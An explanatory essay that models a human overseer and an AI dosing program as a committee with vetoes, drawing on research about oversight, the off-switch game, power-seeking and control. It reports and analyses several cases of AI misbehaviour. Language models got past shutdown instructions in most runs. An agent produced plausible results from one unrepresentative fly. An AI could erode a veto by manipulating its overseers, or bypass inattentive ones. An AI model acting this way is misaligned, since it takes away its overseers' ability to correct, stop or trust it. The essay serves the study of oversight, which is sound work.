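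This isn't a veto, because the people had full control over 280 sentences and none over the other 1,638. Asking them to approve every verdict would have let them overrule an AI that was usually right on those 1,638 as well. On the ward, the equivalent would be a program that implements its own doses when it is confident and leaves the rest entirely to the physician.

### Knowing what one is approving

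Jain and colleagues also tested what an AI should show the people who check its work. For sentences where the AI's confidence was low, they showed different groups different parts of its output.

People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had picked out were right 73.3% of the time, and this was the only form of help that raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people a great deal when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The search results and passages alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

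Another group saw the AI argue for both verdicts. They didn't rely on it too much, but they did no better than people without help and may have ignored it. When the researchers combined the search results and passages with majority voting, and again let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

A veto makes this harder to arrange, because the physician has to see the AI's proposed dose to refuse it, and seeing it may sway them. Jain and colleagues cite one remedy from earlier research, which is to have people commit to their own decision before they see the AI's. A physician could write down a dose first and then compare. That would take up much of the time the program was supposed to save, but a hospital could require it for a random sample of patients.

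The best form of help also changed with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. The search results and passages no longer made a difference, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than those working alone.

Checking a sentence is easier than checking what an agent did over several hours. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so anyone checking only the output would have approved it. When the team looked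 at how the agent had worked, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

The laboratory would have refused this method if it had known what the method did. In the committee model, people compare states, and the laboratory ranks the two states "an average over all the flies" and "one lucky fly" very differently. But both produced the same numbers in the same file. A human who sees only part of each state will approve changes that they would refuse if they saw the rest, even with fixed preferences and full attention.

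Showing people everything isn't much of a solution, because there can be too much to read. Passi and Singh describe five agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words.

A researcher at the laboratory had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to tell when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plotted both and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. If the lines didn't move that way, something had gone wrong before the agent applied any labels. But a plot can look fine even when the labels are off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers.

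Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. In the agent systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and did less to help people understand what the system could do or see what it was doing. The committee model makes a similar mistake by assuming that the human who votes on a proposal understands it.

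### Answers that change

The testers who saw a dangerous command late in a session were less likely to refuse it than those who saw one early. If tiredness explains this, a person's answer depends on how many prompts came before, which the model doesn't allow. A program with a fixed score would still protect the pair from money pumps, but a tired person might approve a series of changes that left them worse off.

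People's answers can also vary even when they aren't tired. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes someone who judges options by two criteria and has no settled way of trading one against the other. If they have to choose anyway, they weigh the criteria a little differently each time, and so may pick x on Monday and y on Tuesday. The paper cites studies that explain various habits of human choice in a similar way, with people first discarding clearly worse options and then choosing among the rest by some secondary rule, often with some randomness.

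Someone might also alternate between x and y because they are indifferent or because they can't tell two similar options apart. An experimenter can distinguish a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option, since only a person with a gap will often still choose the other.

The model of Benavoli and colleagues predicts how often a person will choose one option over another. Suppose a physician compares regimens on glucose control and on ease, giving the two equal weight on average, but the weight on control varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the first regimen is 1 point better than the second on control and 1 point worse on ease, the physician chooses each half the time. Improving the first by 0.2 points on both raises its share to about 84%. If the original differences were 10 points each way, the same improvement would raise its share from 50% to only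 about 54%. A physician who was merely bad at noticing small differences in total value would choose the improved regimen equally often in both cases.

A veto allows a more direct experiment, because nobody has to choose between the two regimens. A clinic could offer A to patients on B, and B to similar patients on A. A physician who refuses both changes has either a preference gap or a tie that they don't bother to act on. The clinic could then improve each offer slightly. If the physician still refuses both, a tie can't explain it, but a general reluctance to change could. To rule that out, the clinic would also need to include some offers with a small but clear advantage and no drawback, such as A for patients on A-minus.

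### Are the AI's own choices consistent?

The model assumes even more consistency from the AI than from the human, because the AI must select every proposal by one fixed score. That assumption fits a program that predicts time in range, but it less obviously fits a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether language models make consistent trade-offs about their own treatment. The researchers told a model to score as many points as possible. It had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt rated the penalty from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked each question 50 times at every level. In one version, picking 2 earned the model free time.

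A model that weighed points against penalties should give up the points once the penalty becomes severe enough. Eight models and six kinds of consequence gave 48 combinations. In 23 of them, severity made a statistically significant difference to the model's choices. Only 5 combinations (10.4%) met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences. The results with no trade-off are weak evidence for this, because a model that always picks 3 is following its instructions and may give the penalty no weight. Its choices would fit a simple utility function. The unstable results are more of a problem for the committee model, since a proposer whose choices shift without any pattern has no fixed score. But the penalties were imaginary and concerned the models themselves. How a model treats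 a threat of deletion in a number game is weak evidence of whether it would rank four insulin regimens the same way every morning. The models from 2025 are also no longer the strongest available.

If a language model's ranking does drift, the pair needs a consistent human to keep it from cycling between the same options. A program might recommend treatment A over B one week and B over A the next, and a physician who approved both recommendations would switch the patient back and forth.

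### What the veto is worth to the AI

So far the veto has only restricted the AI, but in one model the AI benefits from it. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes an AI that wants exactly what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human always judges correctly, they approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting at once, because the human knows whether the action is good and the AI doesn't.

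Now suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.1 | −0.1 |

If the AI thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring to a human with error rate e is worth p − e. So deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the AI would be wrong if it acted. If the AI is 95% sure, deferring is better only if the human's error rate is below 5%.

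The same logic applied in the fact-checking experiment. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was wrong 39.5% of the time and the people's majority was wrong 28.7% of the time, so it made sense to hand these over to people. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was wrong 12.3% of the time and the people 19.4%, so handing over everything would have reduced accuracy.

People who approve too readily let bad actions through much more often than they block good ones. Suppose the human stops 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers in the Claude Code study did, and wrongly stops 3% of good ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 0.864, or about 0.24, and nearly all of the gain is lost. If the human approves 97% of actions without reading them, deferring in this game is worth 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.194, slightly less than the 0.2 from acting at once, because the human refuses good and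 bad actions at the same rate.

So an AI acting only in the human's interest would have a reason to bypass them when they were inattentive. Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of this for an AI that learns the human's preferences from examples. If the human sometimes errs and the AI has no uncertainty about what they want, deferring is never its best choice. The same is true with a human who never errs if asking carries any penalty. In 1,000 simulated cases, an AI that kept only a best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while AIs that also tracked their uncertainty often did.

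Preference gaps make this worse. Suppose a person has to choose between the same two incomparable options ten times, and picks one six times and the other four. An AI that assumes the person has complete preferences will treat the variation as error. If it concludes that this person is wrong 40% of the time and applies that rate to the earlier action, it has nothing to gain from deferring. But the person may have made no mistakes, because they had a preference gap and the AI gave them no way to express it.

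Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers often collect data this way when they train language models, asking people which of two answers is better without letting them call the answers incomparable. They propose adding that option and having the AI learn several utility functions for one person instead of one. The human then keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. The pair follows the same rule, except that here the competing rankings belong to one person.

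With this change, no alternative is better for the AI than deferring to a rational human. That is weaker than the original result, in which deferring to a rational human was always best for an uncertain AI. The AI may now have its own preference gap between deferring and acting, in which case its preferences don't determine which to choose.

A veto serves the dosing program's objective even less. In the off-switch game, the AI's only aim is to serve the human, so a well-judged refusal furthers that aim. The dosing program selects regimens by a fixed score, and a physician who refuses A in favour of B lowers that score even when the refusal is right. The physician's judgement could raise the score only if the developers made the score depend on what the physician wants.

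### When the AI chooses whether to ask

In some recent models, the human can refuse only if the AI asks first. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that when the AI gains by acting alone more often, the human doesn't lose, provided asking is a burden for the AI and the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way. They tested the idea in simple simulated worlds and with two language models, one of which played the human, so the tests don't show how real people would behave.

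Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds that the AI may know things about its proposal that the human can't see. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The operator thinks the chance of a collapse is 30%, so the plan looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would let it go ahead even if asked. The robot can see that the shelf is broken, but asking would lower the payoff without changing the operator's mind, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the robot would ask and the operator would stop it.

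An agent that asks for permission 50 times an hour can't send that signal, because its users learn that most prompts don't matter and treat the one that does like the rest. Claude Code is more selective when it chooses to stop. In Anthropic's February data, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### When the human is a member in name only

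If a physician approves everything, the program alone determines the pair's choices, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. The pair's preferences then have no gaps, and the program's score is the pair's utility function, even though the hospital's procedures still require two approvals. Passi and Singh call such oversight "nominal" and warn that the person doing it may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

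This can happen even with a much more careful physician. Suppose a patient is on B, which the physician prefers, and the program recommends A every morning. The physician means to refuse but approves by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that the patient is still on B is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, after 14 days and below 5% after 60 days. Once the patient is on A, the program has nothing better to recommend, so the patient stays on A.

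Under the strict model, the patient would have stayed on B permanently. But if the human mistakenly approves even a small share of proposals and the program keeps making them, every patient eventually reaches A, the AI's preferred option, whatever they started on. A veto that works 95% of the time therefore only delays the switch to A.

This depends on the program being able to repeat a recommendation. If the clinic's software recorded each refusal and blocked the same recommendation until something about the patient had changed, a single careful refusal would be enough, and the physician would have far fewer prompts to read. Mistaken refusals would also last longer, so the physician would need a way to reverse them.

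## Can the pair be predicted as if it were one agent?

If the human approves everything, the pair is easy to predict because it does whatever raises the AI's score. It is harder to predict when the human refuses changes for the worse.

AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued in 2022 that even then the pair counts as one goal-directed system, meaning one that brings about some objective fairly reliably. An oracle that only suggests plans doesn't do this by itself, but in their view the oracle and the people who carry out its plans do it together, so the usual worries about goal-directed AI apply to the combination. Their argument doesn't rely on utility functions. A system that achieves an objective nobody can achieve today, such as preventing all diseases, must find new ways of doing so. They expect most of those ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating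 people.

One commenter objected that a human and an AI can pursue the human's goals only if the human can control the AI, so the claim assumes a solution to the control problem. The objection is right about the human's goals, but Jenner and Treutlein's definition requires only some objective, which need not be the human's. In the running example, the pair reliably moves patients from Q to A, although the physician would rather have B.

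But patients who start on B stay on B. Wherever the pair starts, an observer can rely only on it reaching a regimen to which no available alternative is better for both members. The observer can't predict from this alone whether that regimen will be A or B.

### What the committee model predicts

The committee model makes more specific predictions. The table compares the pair with an expected utility maximiser. Both have fixed preferences, compare each offer with what they have now, and ignore later offers.

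| Situation | Human and AI, each with a veto | Expected utility maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| A state it has left becomes available again | Never goes back | Goes back only if the two states are tied |
| A change helps one member and harms the other | Stays where it is | Has one utility function, so it takes any change that raises it |
| One of two conflicting options improves slightly | Usually still keeps what it has | Takes the improved option if the two were tied |
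| The same options arrive in a different order | May end up somewhere else | Ends up in the same place, apart from ties |
| A change serves both goals | Takes it | Takes it |

So an observer has to know where the pair started to predict its choices when the members' goals conflict, but hardly needs to when the goals agree. Suppose the clinic can apply for a grant that would pay for better sensors and raise the value of every regimen by 1 in both columns. The pair will want the grant whether the patient is on A or B.

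But both members have to value the money. A program that scores only tomorrow's time in range assigns no value to a grant, so it never recommends applying for one. A program that plans over a year and accounts for what the money will buy would recommend applying. Whether the pair seeks resources therefore depends on how far ahead both members plan. Even a pair that plans far ahead needs both members to approve every purchase, so it could build up money that they can't agree to spend.

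Information is less reliably in both members' interest. Take the earlier drug that leads either to X, which suits only the physician, or to Y, which suits only the program. Each member expects 2 from the drug and 1 from the patient's stable state, so the pair starts it. Suppose a free blood test could show beforehand which result the patient will get. If it showed X, the program wouldn't recommend the drug, and if it showed Y, the physician would refuse it. Either way, the patient would stay in the stable state, and each member would get 1 instead of an expected 2. If they looked ahead, both would rather skip the test.

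An expected utility maximiser never expects to lose from free information, because it can ignore what it learns. If a pair turned down a free, relevant test, an observer would therefore have good evidence that it wasn't a maximiser. Both members would still want a test for an allergy to the insulin in regimen A, because neither gains from an allergic reaction.

Nothing in the table protects anyone outside the pair. A change that suits both the physician and the program passes both vetoes, even if it shifts the burden to another ward.

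### Seeking power without a utility function

Arguments that advanced AI would seek power often assume that it maximises expected utility. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced this assumption with a much weaker one.

They start from a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. So twice as many assignments favour survival as death.

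The agent doesn't have to maximise anything for this to work. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death isn't. They prove that if every setting that leads to death has n variants of its own that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. They treat survival as a simple form of power, since an agent that survives still has choices.

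We can do the same kind of count for the pair. Suppose the human and the AI each rank three outcomes: the cherry, the apple and being switched off. Each has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations. As before, the AI proposes its favourite among the outcomes the human would accept, unless the AI ranks the status quo higher.

| Who decides | Share of combinations in which the system stays on |
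|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| The pair, if "off" is the status quo | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| The pair, if the cherry is the status quo | 29 of 36 (81%) |

A veto favours whichever state is the default, because leaving that state takes two approvals. It therefore doesn't give the pair a general tendency towards or away from survival. The effect comes entirely from disagreement between the members. If they always had the same ranking, the pair would stay on in two thirds of cases from either default, just like the single agent.

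These counts of possible rankings become probabilities only if every combination is equally likely. Critics have attacked this step from counts to probabilities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, and argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a version strong enough to show that AI threatens humanity's existence.

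In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that treats every goal that fits an AI's training as equally likely. As a counterexample to this assumption, Thorstad describes an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes. It probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it never came across one in training. The same objection applies to the 36 combinations. Developers build a dosing program to treat diabetes and physicians train to treat it, so the program's rankings and the physicians' will agree far more often than random ones would.

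*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains an important element of truth and is more likely to predict how AI agents behave if they have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Even absolute power would leave the pair with a conflict, because one patient can't be on both A and B.

Turner and Tadepalli equate power with having more options, but that part of the argument doesn't carry over to the pair, because more options can be bad for the human. Suppose the patient is on Q and only B is available. Both members gain from B, so the patient moves there and the physician gets 3. If the clinic also stocks the insulin for A, the program recommends A instead, and the physician gets 2. A physician who foresaw this would oppose stocking it, whereas a single maximiser is never worse off with one more option. The argument still applies to the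 pursuit of resources that make both members better off.

### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

These predictions would be worthless if the model could explain the opposite behaviour just as easily. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the agent might value that exact history above all others. For example, a creature that only twitches could be maximising a utility function that ranks those twitches highest. Shah concluded that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards such behaviour.

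Richard Ngo traced the difficulty to what an agent has preferences about. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has lost $150 to a money pump if their preferences are about cities, but they may just like round trips if their preferences are about whole journeys.

Ruling out preferences about histories would be too strict. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment could show whether that had happened. Ngo also points out that considering only the present state doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that valued all states equally could do anything.

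Explaining the pair as a committee is open to the same objection. We can remove any cycle by splitting states finely enough, as we saw with hidden state, and explain any refusal by adding an invisible member who objects to everything.

The committee model makes testable predictions once we fix the list of states in advance. With four regimens, there are 12 possible switches between them. The pair either makes each switch or doesn't, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns. An agent that switches only to regimens with higher utility can produce 75 of these patterns. A committee of two can produce 219, and with only four regimens, adding members doesn't increase that number. So the committee model rules out about 95% of the patterns, but it allows nearly three times as many as a utility function does.

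Running this test requires trying all 12 switches, including ones nobody would normally propose. One patient's history provides very little evidence. If a patient moved from Q to A-minus and stayed there, the reason could be a veto, a single agent that likes A-minus best, or a clinic that stopped looking for alternatives.

Shah accepted a similar point in a later discussion, agreeing that expected utility isn't an empty idea if we know what a system would do in circumstances that didn't arise. The other participant gave the example of a bacterium swimming to find food. Once we decide which limited resource matters to the bacterium, a coherence theorem implies claims about it that could turn out to be false. Shah still objected to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent.

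### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behavior, including its response to interventions (deliberate changes to the members or their surroundings).

The definition compares a detailed model, which contains every member, with a simple one, which contains a single agent. We can make an intervention in the detailed model and summarise what the group does. Or we can translate the intervention into a change to the single agent, and see what that agent would do. The simple model is valid if the two results always match:

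P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one. The function τ summarises the group's behaviour, and ω translates the interventions.

A common design for AI systems that learn from rewards has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, while the critic only tries to predict accurately, so neither maximises the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, one agent that maximises reward is still a valid model of the pair. If someone changes which situations bring a reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor chooses according to the new predictions.

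They address the objection that treating something as an agent can be trivial. Treating it as an agent with a constant utility function never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no predictions. So they call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in at least two situations. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever adjusts to anything. An example of such a group would be a program that recommends the same dose to everyone and a physician who signs every recommendation.

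Two agents with the same goal don't always act as one, either. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If they have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there, while a single agent would choose 1 for both. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the two do act as one agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt. In the human-AI pair, the AI could also solve the problem by proposing that both switch to 1, since the human would only have to agree.

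### A simulation with five countries

To measure collective agency, they simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the whole world's, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

The researchers then modelled each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They used 1,000 interventions on the citizens to train a neural network to predict how each intervention would change the countries' utility functions, and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its level before any intervention.

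| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG voting, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins, and under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

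The VCG result was nearly certain in advance. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's function, so a single agent can match each country exactly. The median result is more impressive because nothing guaranteed a good fit. The random dictator result is harder to interpret because the outcome depends on which citizen is picked. That can't be inferred from the intervention, so even a perfect model of the average outcome would make large errors.

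### A test for a human and an AI

None of these voting rules gives anyone a veto, but we can work out how a similar test would turn out with one. On the line used earlier, the human's ideal is 0, the AI's is 8, and a status quo of −6 leads to a result just under 6.

Now suppose an intervention moves the human's ideal to 0.5. The human will accept anything closer to 0.5 than −6 is, which includes every point up to 7, so the result rises to just under 7. The human's ideal moved by 0.5 and the result moved by 1. Until the result reaches the AI's ideal, it follows a simple formula:

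result ≈ 2 × human's ideal − status quo

A single agent whose ideal was always at this point would respond to the interventions just as the pair does. So while the status quo is fixed, the pair passes the test, and it is a non-trivial agent because its behaviour changes. But this agent isn't a compromise between the two members, because the pair's result moves twice as far as the human's ideal did, and an average of their ideals would move less than the human's.

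The agent's goal also depends on where the pair starts. The same human and AI end up at about 6 from a status quo of −6, but at about 2 from a status quo of −2. If half the trials started from each, a model that left out the starting point would have a best prediction of 4, which would be off by about 2 every time. From a status quo of 3, which lies between the two ideals, the pair stays at 3 even if either ideal changes slightly, so an observer would think the pair wanted exactly 3.

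In practice the status quo moves, because each accepted proposal becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the human's ideal is 0 and the pair is at 3, and an alarming report shifts the human's ideal to 5 for one day. The AI proposes a point just under 7 and the human accepts. The next day the human's ideal is back at 0 and the human would like to return to 3, but the AI never proposes it because that would lower the AI's score.

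Changing the human's mind for one day permanently affects the pair, whereas a single agent with a fixed utility function would go back to 3 once the intervention ended. This also gives an AI that plans ahead a reason to influence the human, since a brief change is enough.

To test this, researchers could fit three models to the same data: a single agent with one fixed utility function, a single agent whose choices also depend on the status quo, and a two-member committee. They would then compare how well the models predict the results of interventions that weren't in that data. On the ward, they could change how much weight the program's score gives dangerous lows, tell physicians more about how hard patients find each regimen, or take a drug off the list.

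The most revealing test would be to have the physician propose regimens and the program veto them. Starting from Q, this swap changes the result from A to B, whereas a single agent would choose the same regimen whoever drew up the list. If the model with a status quo predicted everything except this change, an observer could treat the pair as one agent day to day, but would need to know about both members before changing the procedure. A first version of the test would take little computing, since the code for the five countries runs in minutes on an ordinary laptop.

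### Would the pair keep the veto?

So far the veto has been fixed, but a proposal could also be to remove it. Suppose the program's supplier offers the clinic automatic approval. Patients on Q would move to A with or without a review. Without a review, patients on B would move to A as well, and for each of them the physician would lose 1 and the AI's score would rise by 2. If nine in ten patients start on Q and the rest on B, the physician loses 0.1 per patient on average. If the physician values the time saved by skipping reviews at more than 0.1 per patient, both members gain and the pair gives up the veto.

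A physician who gave up the veto would find it hard to get back, because restoring it would lower the AI's score and so the AI wouldn't propose it. A hospital that wants to be able to reverse the decision has to keep the approval rule outside the procedure, so that people can restore it without the AI's agreement.

An AI might also weaken a veto without proposing anything. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable AI with a settled goal has a reason to make human intervention less likely, because people might intervene before it reaches the goal. It could do this without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge until they never used their right to override it.

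Clark thinks that even a goal of promoting human welfare offers little protection. If an AI adds up the welfare of 10,000 people, and ten of them can override it, those ten are only a thousandth of the people it counts. A modest gain for everyone else could outweigh whatever the ten lost from being manipulated.

Clark's argument, as Clark notes, covers only agents with complete preferences. The pair's preferences are incomplete, but the argument can still apply to the AI alone, because the AI's score gives it a complete ranking.

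The AI's incentive is also limited to cases of conflict. On the ward, the program loses nothing from the physician's veto for patients on Q and loses 2 for each patient on B, and a program that can only recommend doses can do little about this. Clark accepts that the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict its strength. Clark also quotes a critic, Gallow, who found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but not towards their own survival.

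One reader of Wentworth's 2019 essay hoped that, if a capable AI can be a committee, one member could veto every plan that would stop people from switching the AI off. Wentworth replied that this member would have to be a utility maximiser that prefers to leave the switch alone, so designers would still need to know how to build one. In the human-AI pair, the human can fill this role because they already want the switch to work. But they can block only the plans that the AI proposes, and only if they recognise what those plans would do to the switch.

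Refusing a proposal is also different from stopping the AI. In the strict model, every change needs both members' agreement, including shutdown. If the AI is already running, the human can reject whatever it proposes next but can't switch it off unless it agrees. The human could get this power by making "off" the status quo, for instance if the AI's permission to run expired every evening. But a ward that depended on the AI would do badly without it, so it would renew the permission on almost any terms. It is simpler to give the human a switch that works without the AI's approval, a power the committee model leaves out.

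An AI could still try to interfere with that switch. Thorstad argues that an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, just as a dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it on command. A shutdown request gives an agent a reason to comply because it is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason. A dosing program with a fixed score has neither reason, because a request doesn't change any regimen's score.

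Experiments on this are limited. Thorstad reviews one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got past the shutdown and answered further questions in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad notes that one model accounted for most of the remaining resistance and that the task was harmless. AI developers have since released much more capable models.

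Training an AI not to care about shutdown can make it perform worse. In a simple grid game that Thorstad describes, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more, enough to collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained to be neutral about how long it runs presses it only about half the time and collects fewer coins on average. The loss grows without limit if the extra moves put more and more coins within reach. A person could avoid this loss by pressing the button whenever a longer run was worthwhile, as long as the agent left that decision to them.
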